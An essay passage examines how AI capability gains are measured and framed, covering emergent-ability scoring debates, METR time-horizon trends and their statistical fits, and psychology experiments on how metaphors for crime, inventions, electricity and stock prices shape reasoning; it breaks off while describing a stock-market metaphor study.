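| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens in 20 | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Per-token accuracy rises by 10 points, then 5, then 4, so its graph levels off. The share of answers that are entirely correct rises by 11 points, then 24, then 46, so its graph gets steeper. A writer could report from the left-hand column that the models are maturing, or from the right-hand column that an ability has emerged. Both columns are accurate, so choosing which score to report is a kind of emphasis framing.

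Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models and their successors, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit only for a perfect answer, the models seemed to gain the ability abruptly. When they instead counted how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will score zero on a test of 100 sums about nine times in ten, so a short test can fail to detect a weak ability. When the researchers added more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

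Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests that had supplied many of the claimed cases. More than 92 per cent of these cases appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. On multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump, the jump disappeared when they used a score based on the probability the model gives to each option. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a harsher scoring rule. Their formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which they admit is false, since one wrong token makes others more or less likely. The formula is still good enough to show that a smooth change can look abrupt.

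Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring may disguise a series of small gains as emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were already giving higher probability to the right answer while their test scores stayed near chance. They didn't think scoring was the whole explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no long answer in which errors can accumulate. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice marking also has a sharp threshold. A model that raises its probability for the right option from 10 to 45 per cent gets no credit if a wrong option is at 50, but gets full credit once a small further rise makes the right option the most probable.

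A jump that comes from the scoring rule can still matter to users. Someone adding up an invoice needs every digit of the total to be right, and the last model in the table can do that for her while the first can't. The dispute matters more for prediction, because a developer who had tracked per-token accuracy could have seen the improvement coming.

### Jumps that survive a gentler score

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the mirage argument fully dispelled the notion of emergence. One reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compares models by pre-training loss instead of size. This loss is the average error a model makes in predicting the next token during training. The researchers tested models saved at different points in their training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. They measured accuracy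 and two continuous scores, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. All three measures began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain value.

This is a good reason to doubt that a continuous score always removes the effect. It doesn't show a leap, because a threshold only marks where improvement starts, and the improvement after that could be fast or slow. The threshold might even make abilities easier to predict. Loss tends to fall smoothly with scale, so developers who know an ability's threshold can estimate which future model will cross it. But they can only learn the threshold from a model that has already crossed it, so the ability's first appearance could still surprise them.

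*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, also cites evidence of emergence under continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. This looks like a real reorganisation, but the models were small and the measures describe their text in general, so it is unclear how much the result implies about useful skills in large models.

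Partial credit can mislead as well. If the correct sum is 7,000, the answer 3,000 has three of its four digits right but is off by 4,000. On a score that counts correct digits, a model that learned to end its answers in plausible digits would improve smoothly without learning to add. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally that whether a score is continuous matters less than what it shows about mastery of the task.

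Krakauer and colleagues object to both sides' use of the word "emergence". In complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, a property is emergent when a new and much shorter description of the system still predicts its behaviour. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows, without following each molecule. This definition doesn't require an abrupt change, and McKenzie makes the same point about physics. On this account, to show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find the compressed description inside the network, such as an internal method for adding that works on any numbers. Even a sharp rise in a test score can't show that the network contains one.

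They also distinguish systems whose complexity comes from simple parts, such as crystals, from systems that absorb it from a complex environment, such as brains, economies and language models. For the second kind, they note, people often replace "emerged" with "engineered", "developed", "evolved", "trained" or "learned". They think very few features of language models have much to do with emergence in any technical sense, and that familiar ideas such as learning, inference and compression describe them adequately. They add "and perhaps development", which leaves some room for the language of maturation.

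On current evidence, readers are usually right to infer from "emerged" that small models failed a test and large ones passed it. Much less evidence supports the inference that nothing had been improving beforehand, and almost none supports the inference that the change happened overnight.

### Growth in the length of tasks

Percentage scores are a poor guide to long-run growth because they stop at 100. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed a measure without that limit. Its staff pay skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. They then run each AI model on the same tasks, typically six times per task, and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time:

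chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has a 50 per cent chance on a two-hour task, 67 per cent on a one-hour task and 33 per cent on a four-hour task. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that the horizon is not the time an AI system can work unattended. When a system can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

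*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons rising from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four in 2024. METR then added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months, but includes a prediction that the pace would slow again. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (November 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time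 of four months.

All these rates count as "exponential growth", but they produce very different results. A one-hour horizon grows to about 11 hours in two years if it doubles every seven months, and to 64 hours if it doubles every four.

It has also become harder to measure the best models. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and by February 2026 few were left. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even its enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated". METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Somebody who saw the points bunch up near 16 hours could easily mistake this limit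 of the test for a halt in the models' progress.

In November METR extended the series with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and in the rest of the title they describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

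Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always raise its difficulty for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the time horizon took 21 months to rise from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 minutes with o1, mostly within the range where difficulty hardly changes. It then rose eighteenfold in 14 months, over a range where difficulty increases more. If the 12-hour estimate is even roughly right, recent progress has been more impressive than a straight line on METR's chart suggests.

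### Exponential or S-shaped

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential, is steepest at its inflection point and then flattens towards a ceiling. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which would mean that the steepest part of the rise was already over.

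They also offer a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, a system's capability is its base capability multiplied by a factor for reasoning, which is training to work through a problem before answering. Each part follows its own sigmoid. When one technology starts to flatten, a newer one is still rising steeply, so their product can look like a single exponential. They prove that this pattern ends when the last technology passes its inflection point. They date the inflection for base capability to November 2024 and for reasoning to June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

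Ge and colleagues' statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears. Their simple sigmoid has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 per cent error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimise the error in the horizon itself, so a 50 per cent error on a model with a 4-minute horizon counts far less than a 10 per cent error on one with a 2-hour horizon, and the last few models largely determine the curve. The exponential version of their two-part model also suggests that the fitting method matters. It can reproduce METR's curve exactly if the reasoning factor has no effect, yet its error is more than eight times METR's. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they checked every curve only against the data used to fit it. They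 call their account a plausible alternative to METR's and do not claim to have refuted METR's.

METR's page does not mention their paper, but it gives two reasons for not fitting a sigmoid. METR sees no sign that growth is slowing, and small differences in early data can lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling. On a sigmoid with ceiling K, the percentage growth rate at height h is its starting rate multiplied by (1 − h ÷ K). If the ceiling were 100 hours, growth would be only 1 per cent below its starting rate when the horizon was one hour, and 10 per cent below it at ten hours. Nobody could detect so small a slowdown in measurements as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6. This is also a reason to doubt that growth will stay exponential, because a curve that will flatten at 100 hours looks almost identical to an exponential at first.

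Later measurements make the simple sigmoid hard to defend. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date, and METR gives it a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to GPT-5 has a ceiling of about four and a half hours at most. Lee's figure of three hours for GPT-5 would raise that ceiling to about six. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as Ge and colleagues' paper, had a horizon of 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval was 5 hours. It also exceeded the exponential forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster explains that extending the 2019–2025 trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of 2026, and that their own median guess was 24 hours. A month after that forecast, the best model had already reached about half of the 24 hours.

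The two-part model has held up a little better, since its predictions differ from METR's forecast only after July 2026. Evidence since then doesn't suggest a plateau. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of benchmark scores (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. The finding covers one company, uses that company's version of the index and includes models the company has not released.

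Data from ordinary work point to slower growth. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's figures for the length of research tasks its systems complete inside the company. At 80 per cent success, that length grew between June and October 2026, but far more slowly than the extrapolations imply. Although five months is a short record, this is a reason to doubt that the doubling time on METR's tasks applies to work in general.

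"Growing" is therefore a fair description of AI capabilities from 2019 to 2026 on tasks that a computer can mark. Whether they keep growing at that rate depends partly on whether researchers find another advance to follow reasoning, which nobody can predict by extending a curve through past results.

### From longer tasks to "more capable"

METR's chart is influential well beyond software engineering. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that investors study it for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off. The article also repeats the claim that the chart is holding up the world's stock markets, calling this perhaps only a slight exaggeration. These investors want to know how capable AI is becoming, and they could easily read "tasks twice as long" as "twice as capable".

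O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, worry that policymakers will underestimate exponential change, as people tend to do. They start from METR's finding that the length of task that models can complete with 80 per cent success doubles every seven months. They call this a doubling of task difficulty and then of "AI capabilities", and conclude that AI systems become more than three times as capable each year. Extending the trend, they expect AI in 2030 to be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5. They add that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

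The arithmetic is correct, since doubling every seven months means multiplying by about 3.3 each year. But the projections are in hours of human work, and capability has no corresponding unit. By these projections, GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. In the same article, O'Neill and colleagues cite a framework that scores AI across ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 scores 27 per cent and GPT-5 scores 57, which makes GPT-5 about twice as capable. Neither ratio is wrong as a measurement, and they differ only because of the choice of scale.

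The token example suggests why task length can grow so much faster than other measures. If a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5 per cent, that rises to 138 steps. Ge and colleagues cite research on this effect, in which ever smaller gains in the accuracy of single steps produce exponential growth in the length of task a model can finish. Real systems can notice and repair their mistakes, so this calculation is a simplification. In this example, half a percentage point more accuracy, half as many errors and tasks twice as long are equivalent frames for the same improvement. "Twice as capable" is not equivalent to these, because it adds a claim about everything else the system can do.

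METR rejects the claim that an eight-hour horizon means AI can do a day's work in any job. Its tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and the people it times are new to the project, more like freelancers in their first week than experienced employees. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The systems it tested also did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it.

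In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR's tasks involve no other people or AI agents, seldom require care with limited resources and rarely penalise mistakes. He thinks the results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He is right that the chart alone can't show that AI will do so, but "almost nothing" is too strong. A move from 4-minute to 12-hour programming tasks in three years is a large change in what a machine can do, even if programmers spend much of their week on other things.

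### Maturity and human level

The measurements give little support to the fixed order of stages that "maturing" implies, such as children usually learning to stand before they run. A version of PaLM had 14 abilities that larger models from other families lacked. Abilities that Wei and colleagues first saw only in very large models later appeared in smaller ones after researchers improved the training. METR calls AI's abilities "jagged" compared with people's, and on the ten-area framework current models do well at mathematics and writing but badly at storing long-term memories. This unevenness makes it hard to give a model a single age, as Aschenbrenner tries to do by comparing models with schoolchildren.

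Progress on any test with a maximum score must eventually slow. A model that rises from 20 to 60 problems out of 100 can gain at most 40 more, so its progress will seem to mature even if engineers are improving it as fast as ever. METR's time horizon has no maximum, and progress on it has not clearly slowed. Unlike a child approaching adulthood, AI at Anthropic has recently been developing faster as it gets older and more advanced, partly because models help to make their successors, although human researchers still direct the work.

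Machines have no general limit at human ability, although comparing AI to a growing child can also suggest that it will level off there. As Krakauer and colleagues point out, calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for over a century. They expect many capabilities of language models to exceed human ones in the same way, but doubt that this would amount to intelligence, which they think consists in doing more with a few ideas. Human ability does limit what researchers can easily measure. METR's scale depends on timing people who have finished the tasks, which becomes slow and expensive when a task takes weeks.

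Where AI remains below human level, the reason seems to be the type of task more than the age of the technology. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, developers have made their fastest gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reward the model thousands of times. Training a model to choose a good research question is harder, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was right.

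## Metaphor experiments on subjects other than AI

A metaphor that poorly fits the measurements misleads people only if they reason from it. Psychologists have tested whether people reason from metaphors for crime, politics, inventions and electricity. In a typical experiment, two groups get the same facts described with different metaphors, and the researchers compare their answers.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

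Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a literal virus or wild beast. Those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source, look for a vaccine and teach residents better hygiene, while those who imagined a beast wanted to hunt it down and kill or cage it. The researchers predicted that readers would similarly want to treat causes such as poverty if crime was described as a virus, and to catch and jail criminals if it was described as a beast.

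In the main experiment, 485 students read a short report about crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the rest that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same figures, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 in three years. The students then wrote what Addison should do about crime. Coders who didn't know which version a student had read sorted the proposals into enforcement, such as more police and harsher sentences, and reform, such as better schools and a stronger economy. Enforcement made up 74 per cent of the proposals from students who had read about a beast, and 56 per cent from those who had read about a virus. In another experiment, the two versions differed only in the word "beast" or "virus", and the gap was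 almost as large, at 71 to 54 per cent.

To find out how the metaphors worked, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked new participants to give a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. Both groups proposed enforcement about equally often, so having the word in mind was not enough to change their proposals. In a further experiment, people chose one of four issues to investigate, and 40 per cent of those who read the beast metaphor chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 per cent of those who read the virus metaphor. That difference disappeared when the researchers moved the metaphor from the report's first sentence to its last, even though people then read it just before answering. They concluded that a metaphor shapes how people interpret what follows it. Addison's weakened "defense systems", for instance, could bring to mind either a broken fence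 or a failing immune system. If AI metaphors work in the same way, saying that AI is in its infancy will influence readers more at the start of an article than at the end.

When the researchers asked the students to underline the most influential part of the report, only 3 per cent marked the metaphor, while most marked the crime figures. Thibodeau and Boroditsky call the metaphor's influence covert, but this task doesn't quite show that, because someone can notice a metaphor, be swayed by it and still think the crime figures matter more. Their follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), offers better evidence, because the metaphor also affected people who couldn't remember it. In the first experiment by Holmes and colleagues on girls and boys, by contrast, most participants cited the wording.

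### A failed replication and a disputed option

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments with a stricter design and found no effect of the metaphor. They added a version that simply called crime "a problem". They also wrote versions without the report's other metaphors, so that a city "in good shape" became "secure". In two of the experiments, they asked people about policies both before and after they read the report.

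The participants were 253 Dutch people and three groups of Americans, numbering 259, 252 and 1,026. They read a text that called crime a beast, a virus or a problem, and ranked five policies for dealing with it. The researchers counted how many of each person's top two policies involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, the average was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Removing the supporting metaphors from the text made no difference.

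Reading the report did change people's minds, whichever version they read. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among the Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 among the Americans. Steen and colleagues think that reading about crime makes people favour enforcement. Some of the rise may come from the questions, since the one asked before reading was about a country's top ten cities and the one asked afterwards was about a single city with soaring crime. The result still matters for studies of AI descriptions, because news that a model's score has risen from 20 to 60 may change readers' expectations far more than the choice between "grew" and "emerged".

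The original researchers replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015). They objected that Steen and colleagues' three smaller experiments had as few as 36 people per version, too few to detect an effect of the expected size. They also argued that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, differently. On a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement, its average rating fell from 59 among 35 people in 2011 to 37 among 242 people in 2014. Steen and colleagues had counted it as enforcement, as the earlier studies did. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined the relevant part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own, and analysed the results with the policy counted as enforcement and then as reform.

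| Experiment | People | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own proposal, several metaphorical phrases (2011) | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| Own proposal, one metaphorical word (2011) | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Own proposal, synonym task only (2011) | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| Choice of issue, metaphor first (2011) | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| Choice of issue, metaphor last (2011) | 172 | 31% | 36% |
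| Five policies, neighbourhood watch as enforcement (combined data) | 876 | 54% | 61% |
| Five policies, neighbourhood watch as reform (combined data) | 876 | 34% | 30% |
| Two policies, patrols or education (2015) | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The metaphors seem to have the opposite effect to the one the theory predicts if neighbourhood watch is counted as enforcement. If it is counted as reform, the difference is in the predicted direction but is only about 4 points. The new ratings support counting it as reform, though researchers who reconsider a coding after a failed replication have some freedom to find what they expect.

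Wording probably affected people's choices in the combined data, because virus and beast readers' choices across all five policies differed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.003). Nearly all of the difference came from neighbourhood watch, which 32 per cent of virus readers and 20 per cent of beast readers put first. Economic programmes are a clear case of reform, but more beast readers (24 per cent) than virus readers (18 per cent) chose them, contrary to the prediction.

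Thibodeau and Boroditsky report a statistically significant effect on enforcement after the recoding, but the coefficient they cite applies to women, and the same model's adjustment for men cancels it almost exactly. In a plain comparison of 34 with 30 per cent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The experiment with two policies avoids the dispute over coding, and its gap of about 8 points is the best evidence in the reply. That gap is barely significant in their test and narrowly misses the usual threshold when the two groups are compared directly.

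In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) asked 115 students and graduates to write their own proposals. Among the 85 who clearly favoured one approach, participants who had read the beast metaphor proposed enforcement more often. The difference was significant in a test for an effect only in the predicted direction (p = 0.034), but not when they included the mixed answers, as the original study had. They call this a successful replication, which seems to overstate the result.

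The 2011 paper claimed that the metaphors divided people more than party politics did, with gaps of about 18 points between metaphors and 8 or 9 between Republicans and other participants. Later data don't support this. In the experiment with two policies, 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats chose patrols, a 22-point gap that was almost three times as large as the gap between metaphors. A single word may still shift support for a crime policy by a few points, but its influence is weak compared with that of the opinions people already hold.

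It is also unclear whether the people who shifted were reasoning by analogy. For their reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky described two city officials, one who called crime a beast and one who called it a virus, and asked participants to guess which policy each supported. People tended to match patrols and prison with the official who said "beast", and the economy, education and neighbourhood watch with the one who said "virus". A metaphor can therefore suggest which policy the speaker favours, and some readers of the Addison report may have followed what they took to be the writer's advice.

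The crime studies are relevant to AI mainly as evidence about policy support. Participants said what Addison should do or investigate, but they were not asked to predict the number of murders the following year. In some experiments on descriptions of stock prices, participants do make forecasts.

### Averages over many studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. They measured effects with Cohen's d:

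d = (average with the metaphor − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The overall effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If people's forecasts of an AI model's next score out of 100 had a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of this size would move the average forecast by less than 3 points.

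Two earlier meta-analyses of metaphorical words, by Sopory and Dillard in 2002 and Van Stee in 2018, also found metaphors more persuasive than literal wording across a wide range of subjects. Brugman and colleagues analysed both metaphorical words and metaphorical concepts, and found a much larger effect for concepts (0.22, from 36 studies) than for words (0.04, from 55 studies).

Researchers studying metaphorical words change a few expressions and leave the rest of the text alone. For example, one group might read that the euro is "under fire", while another reads a literal version. In studies of metaphorical concepts, the comparison organises the whole message. A news story can treat an election as a game by focusing on who is ahead in the polls, without using a word such as "race". Brugman and colleagues suggest that concepts have larger effects because the metaphor makes up more of what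 people read.

Another explanation is that the facts differ too. A story about polls and tactics contains different information from a story about tax policy, so much of the 0.22 may come from emphasis framing. The researchers also decided whether a concept was metaphorical by looking up the name of the frame in a dictionary. They counted a "view frame" as metaphorical because a view is literally something like a sight of mountains or the sea. A participant in such a study could have read no noticeable metaphor. The effect for words is therefore a better guide to what happens when an editor replaces "improved" with "grew", while the effect for concepts is more relevant when a writer presents AI as a child throughout an article and chooses facts to match.

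The effect also varied with the outcome measured. Metaphorical words had an effect of 0.27 on beliefs, such as who is to blame or how serious a threat is, but only 0.03 on attitudes, such as support for a policy. Expectations about AI capabilities are beliefs, so the larger figure is more relevant. In the forecasting example, it would mean a shift of about 7 points. But it comes from only 16 studies, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.06 to 0.48, or about 1.5 to 12 points. None of the effects on people's intended behaviour was statistically significant.

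These averages may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as happens when journals reject small studies that find no effect. The average effect was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, although this difference could be due to chance. After one statistical correction for missing studies, the overall average was 0.11.

The averages may also understate how much the choice between two metaphors matters for AI. Brugman and colleagues compared each metaphor with a non-metaphorical version, and left out the 2011 crime study because it had none. If "emerged" raised forecasts by 3 points and "matured" lowered them by 3, each would differ from a neutral wording by 3 points, but they would differ from each other by 6. A neutral wording is also hard to find. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point out that replacing "beast" with "problem"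 removes a metaphor but also makes the sentence less vivid.

### Light bulbs and seeds

The contrast between "emerged" and "grew" closely resembles one in how people describe inventions. An idea can appear like a light bulb switching on, or it can be a seed that someone nurtures. Elmore and Luna-Lucero (2016), in *Light Bulbs or Seeds?*, investigated whether the light bulb metaphor makes people think of good ideas as exceptional events that happen suddenly and without effort. In the seed metaphor, as Time reports, the idea "took root" and bore fruit.

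According to Fortune's *We Want Men to Be ‘Geniuses’ and Women to Be ‘Nurturers’* (2016), 700 adults in three experiments rated how exceptional ideas were. Comparing an idea to a light bulb made it seem exceptional only when the inventor was a man, while a woman's ideas seemed exceptional only when they were compared to nurtured seeds. *Metaphors bias perceptions of scientific discovery* (2016) reports that the metaphor also influenced how able people thought the inventor was. Elmore, one of the researchers, says that people associate nurturing with women, so the seed fits their idea of a female inventor better. She and Luna-Lucero conclude that metaphors of effort may help people see women as capable of innovation. Although the light bulb symbolizes effortless insight, the Association for Psychological Science's *What’s the Big Idea?* points out that Edison went through about 1,000 versions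 of the real one.

These experiments suggest that describing how something came about can change how good people think it is. A model that solves 60 problems might therefore seem more remarkable if its ability "emerged" than if it "grew". But the participants judged ideas that already existed, so the experiments give no evidence about what people expect to happen next. The metaphor of a nurtured seed also draws attention to the gardener's work, whereas most talk of AI growth, such as "AI capabilities are growing", doesn't mention the people who develop the AI.

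The reversal by gender shows that researchers can't predict a metaphor's effect from what it implies alone, since the same light bulb metaphor helped men and not women. The reversal can't carry over directly to AI, because an AI model has no gender for people to hold stereotypes about. But people may respond to a description depending on how well it fits what they already believe about the subject. Someone who sees AI as a machine might find "matured" absurd, while someone who sees it as a kind of mind might take the word seriously. If the word lowered one person's forecast and raised the other's, an experiment that reported only the average could miss both effects. Seven hundred people over three experiments is also a modest number for detecting a reversal, because researchers must compare four groups (two metaphors for each gender) instead of two.

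### Electricity as water or crowds

Questions about electrical circuits have agreed right answers, unlike questions about crime policy or how exceptional an idea is, so it is easier to tell whether a metaphor has led people into a mistake. The 2011 crime paper cites a 1983 study by Gentner and Gentner, in which people reasoned about electric current in systematically different ways depending on whether it was compared to flowing water or teeming crowds. Each comparison can lead someone to a particular error about a simple circuit.

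The current in a circuit equals the voltage divided by the resistance, so a 9-volt battery connected to a 9-ohm resistor produces a current of 1 ampere. If someone adds an identical resistor beside the first, giving the current two paths, each path carries 1 ampere and the total rises to 2. A person who pictures electricity as flowing water may think of a resistor as an obstruction in a pipe, and wrongly predict that two obstructions will let less current through than one. A person who pictures it as a crowd leaving a stadium may think of a resistor as a gate, which makes it easy to see that a second gate beside the first lets twice as many people out.

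The water analogy is more accurate for batteries than the crowd analogy. Connecting two 9-volt batteries end to end gives 18 volts and doubles the current through a single resistor. Connecting them side by side gives 9 volts and about the same current as one battery. Water tanks behave similarly, because stacking two tanks doubles the height of the water and so the pressure at the bottom, while placing them side by side leaves the height unchanged. A crowd has no obvious equivalent of a battery. Someone who imagines a battery as a group of people pushing from behind would expect a second group to add force wherever it stood, and so would wrongly expect a second battery connected side by side to increase the current.

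Neither metaphor makes these errors inevitable. Someone who thinks of two separate pipes, instead of two obstructions in one pipe, will get the resistors right. As the example shows, a metaphor can help with one question and mislead on another, so it is too crude to ask whether it is good or bad. "Grown" may work like this for AI. Researchers could test this by asking people who had read "grown" and people who had read "built" whether engineers choose each of a model's weights, and whether a finished model keeps improving by itself. They could then check the answers against the facts about training.

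### Who responds to a metaphor

People's earlier opinions predict their answers much better than the metaphor does. In the Dutch experiment by Steen and colleagues, people who ranked an enforcement policy first before reading the report had about 7 times the odds of doing so afterwards, compared with people who hadn't. In the American experiment, the odds were 14 times as high. Many people also have opinions about AI before they read an article on it, so a new description may do little to change them.

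The evidence that a metaphor's effect depends on political views is weaker. In the 2011 crime experiments, 63 per cent of answers from Democrats and Independents matched the metaphor, compared with 49 per cent of those from Republicans, but only 85 Republicans took part in the two experiments behind these figures. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky analysed the later data, they allowed the metaphor's effect to differ by party, but none of their best-fitting models included such a difference. The models instead included differences by sex or reading time, although men and women had responded equally in 2011. Because the groups that seemed most susceptible changed from one sample to the next, the differences may be noise.

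Prior knowledge ought to change how much a metaphor affects people, but researchers disagree about how. Some studies cited by Steen and colleagues found that political framing works best on people who know little about politics, while others found that people need some knowledge before a frame can influence them. Steen and colleagues also raise the possibility that a metaphor affects people only when they need it to understand the subject. Most people can understand rising crime without comparing it to a beast. They may need a metaphor more to understand how a language model is trained, in which case the crime experiments would underestimate the effect of AI metaphors on the public. AI researchers would need the metaphor less and should respond less. Brugman and colleagues could not test the influence of political knowledge because too few of the studies they combined had measured it. But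 they found that metaphorical concepts had about half as much effect on science and education topics (0.11) as on others (0.23), which is a reason not to expect especially large effects for AI.

Extending a metaphor over several phrases seems to add little. In the 2011 experiments, the gap between people who read about crime as a beast and those who read about it as a virus was 18 points with several metaphorical phrases and 17 points with a single word. Steen and colleagues found that supporting metaphors didn't change which policies people preferred, though they helped people remember the main metaphor in two of the four experiments.

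Experimenters may also be testing milder metaphors than the ones people worry about. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a systematic review, found that the metaphors in scholars' analyses of political texts were typically more negative and extreme than those in experiments. Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub is a much stronger image than the word "grew", so an experiment on one would be a poor guide to the effect of the other.

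## Experiments on how a trend is worded and drawn

Stock market commentary is better than crime reports for studying expectations, because it describes a line on a chart and the audience can then predict where the line will go. In *Metaphors and the market*, Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006) gave people the same day's prices with different descriptions and asked them to predict what would happen the next day. This experiment comes closest to testing whether "grew", "emerged" or "matured" would change the trajectory people expect for AI capabilities.

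### An index that climbs

Morris and colleagues compared two kinds of metaphor. An agent metaphor describes a price as if it were a person or animal acting on purpose, as in saying that the Nasdaq, an index of share prices, "climbed higher". An object metaphor describes it as a thing that outside forces move, as in "the Nasdaq was pushed higher". People tend to explain someone's behaviour by lasting traits or goals, but a rock's movement by whatever has just hit it. Since lasting traits or goals would probably continue to drive behaviour, the researchers predicted that agent metaphors would lead people to expect a trend to continue.

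The participants, undergraduates at Cornell University, each saw six days of Nasdaq prices, three rising and three falling. The researchers made the falling days by turning the rising ones upside down and altering them slightly to disguise this. Each day came with a remark by a television commentator. Some participants read agent metaphors throughout, some read object metaphors and some read plain descriptions. Some saw the prices as a line graph, and others saw them as a row of numbers.

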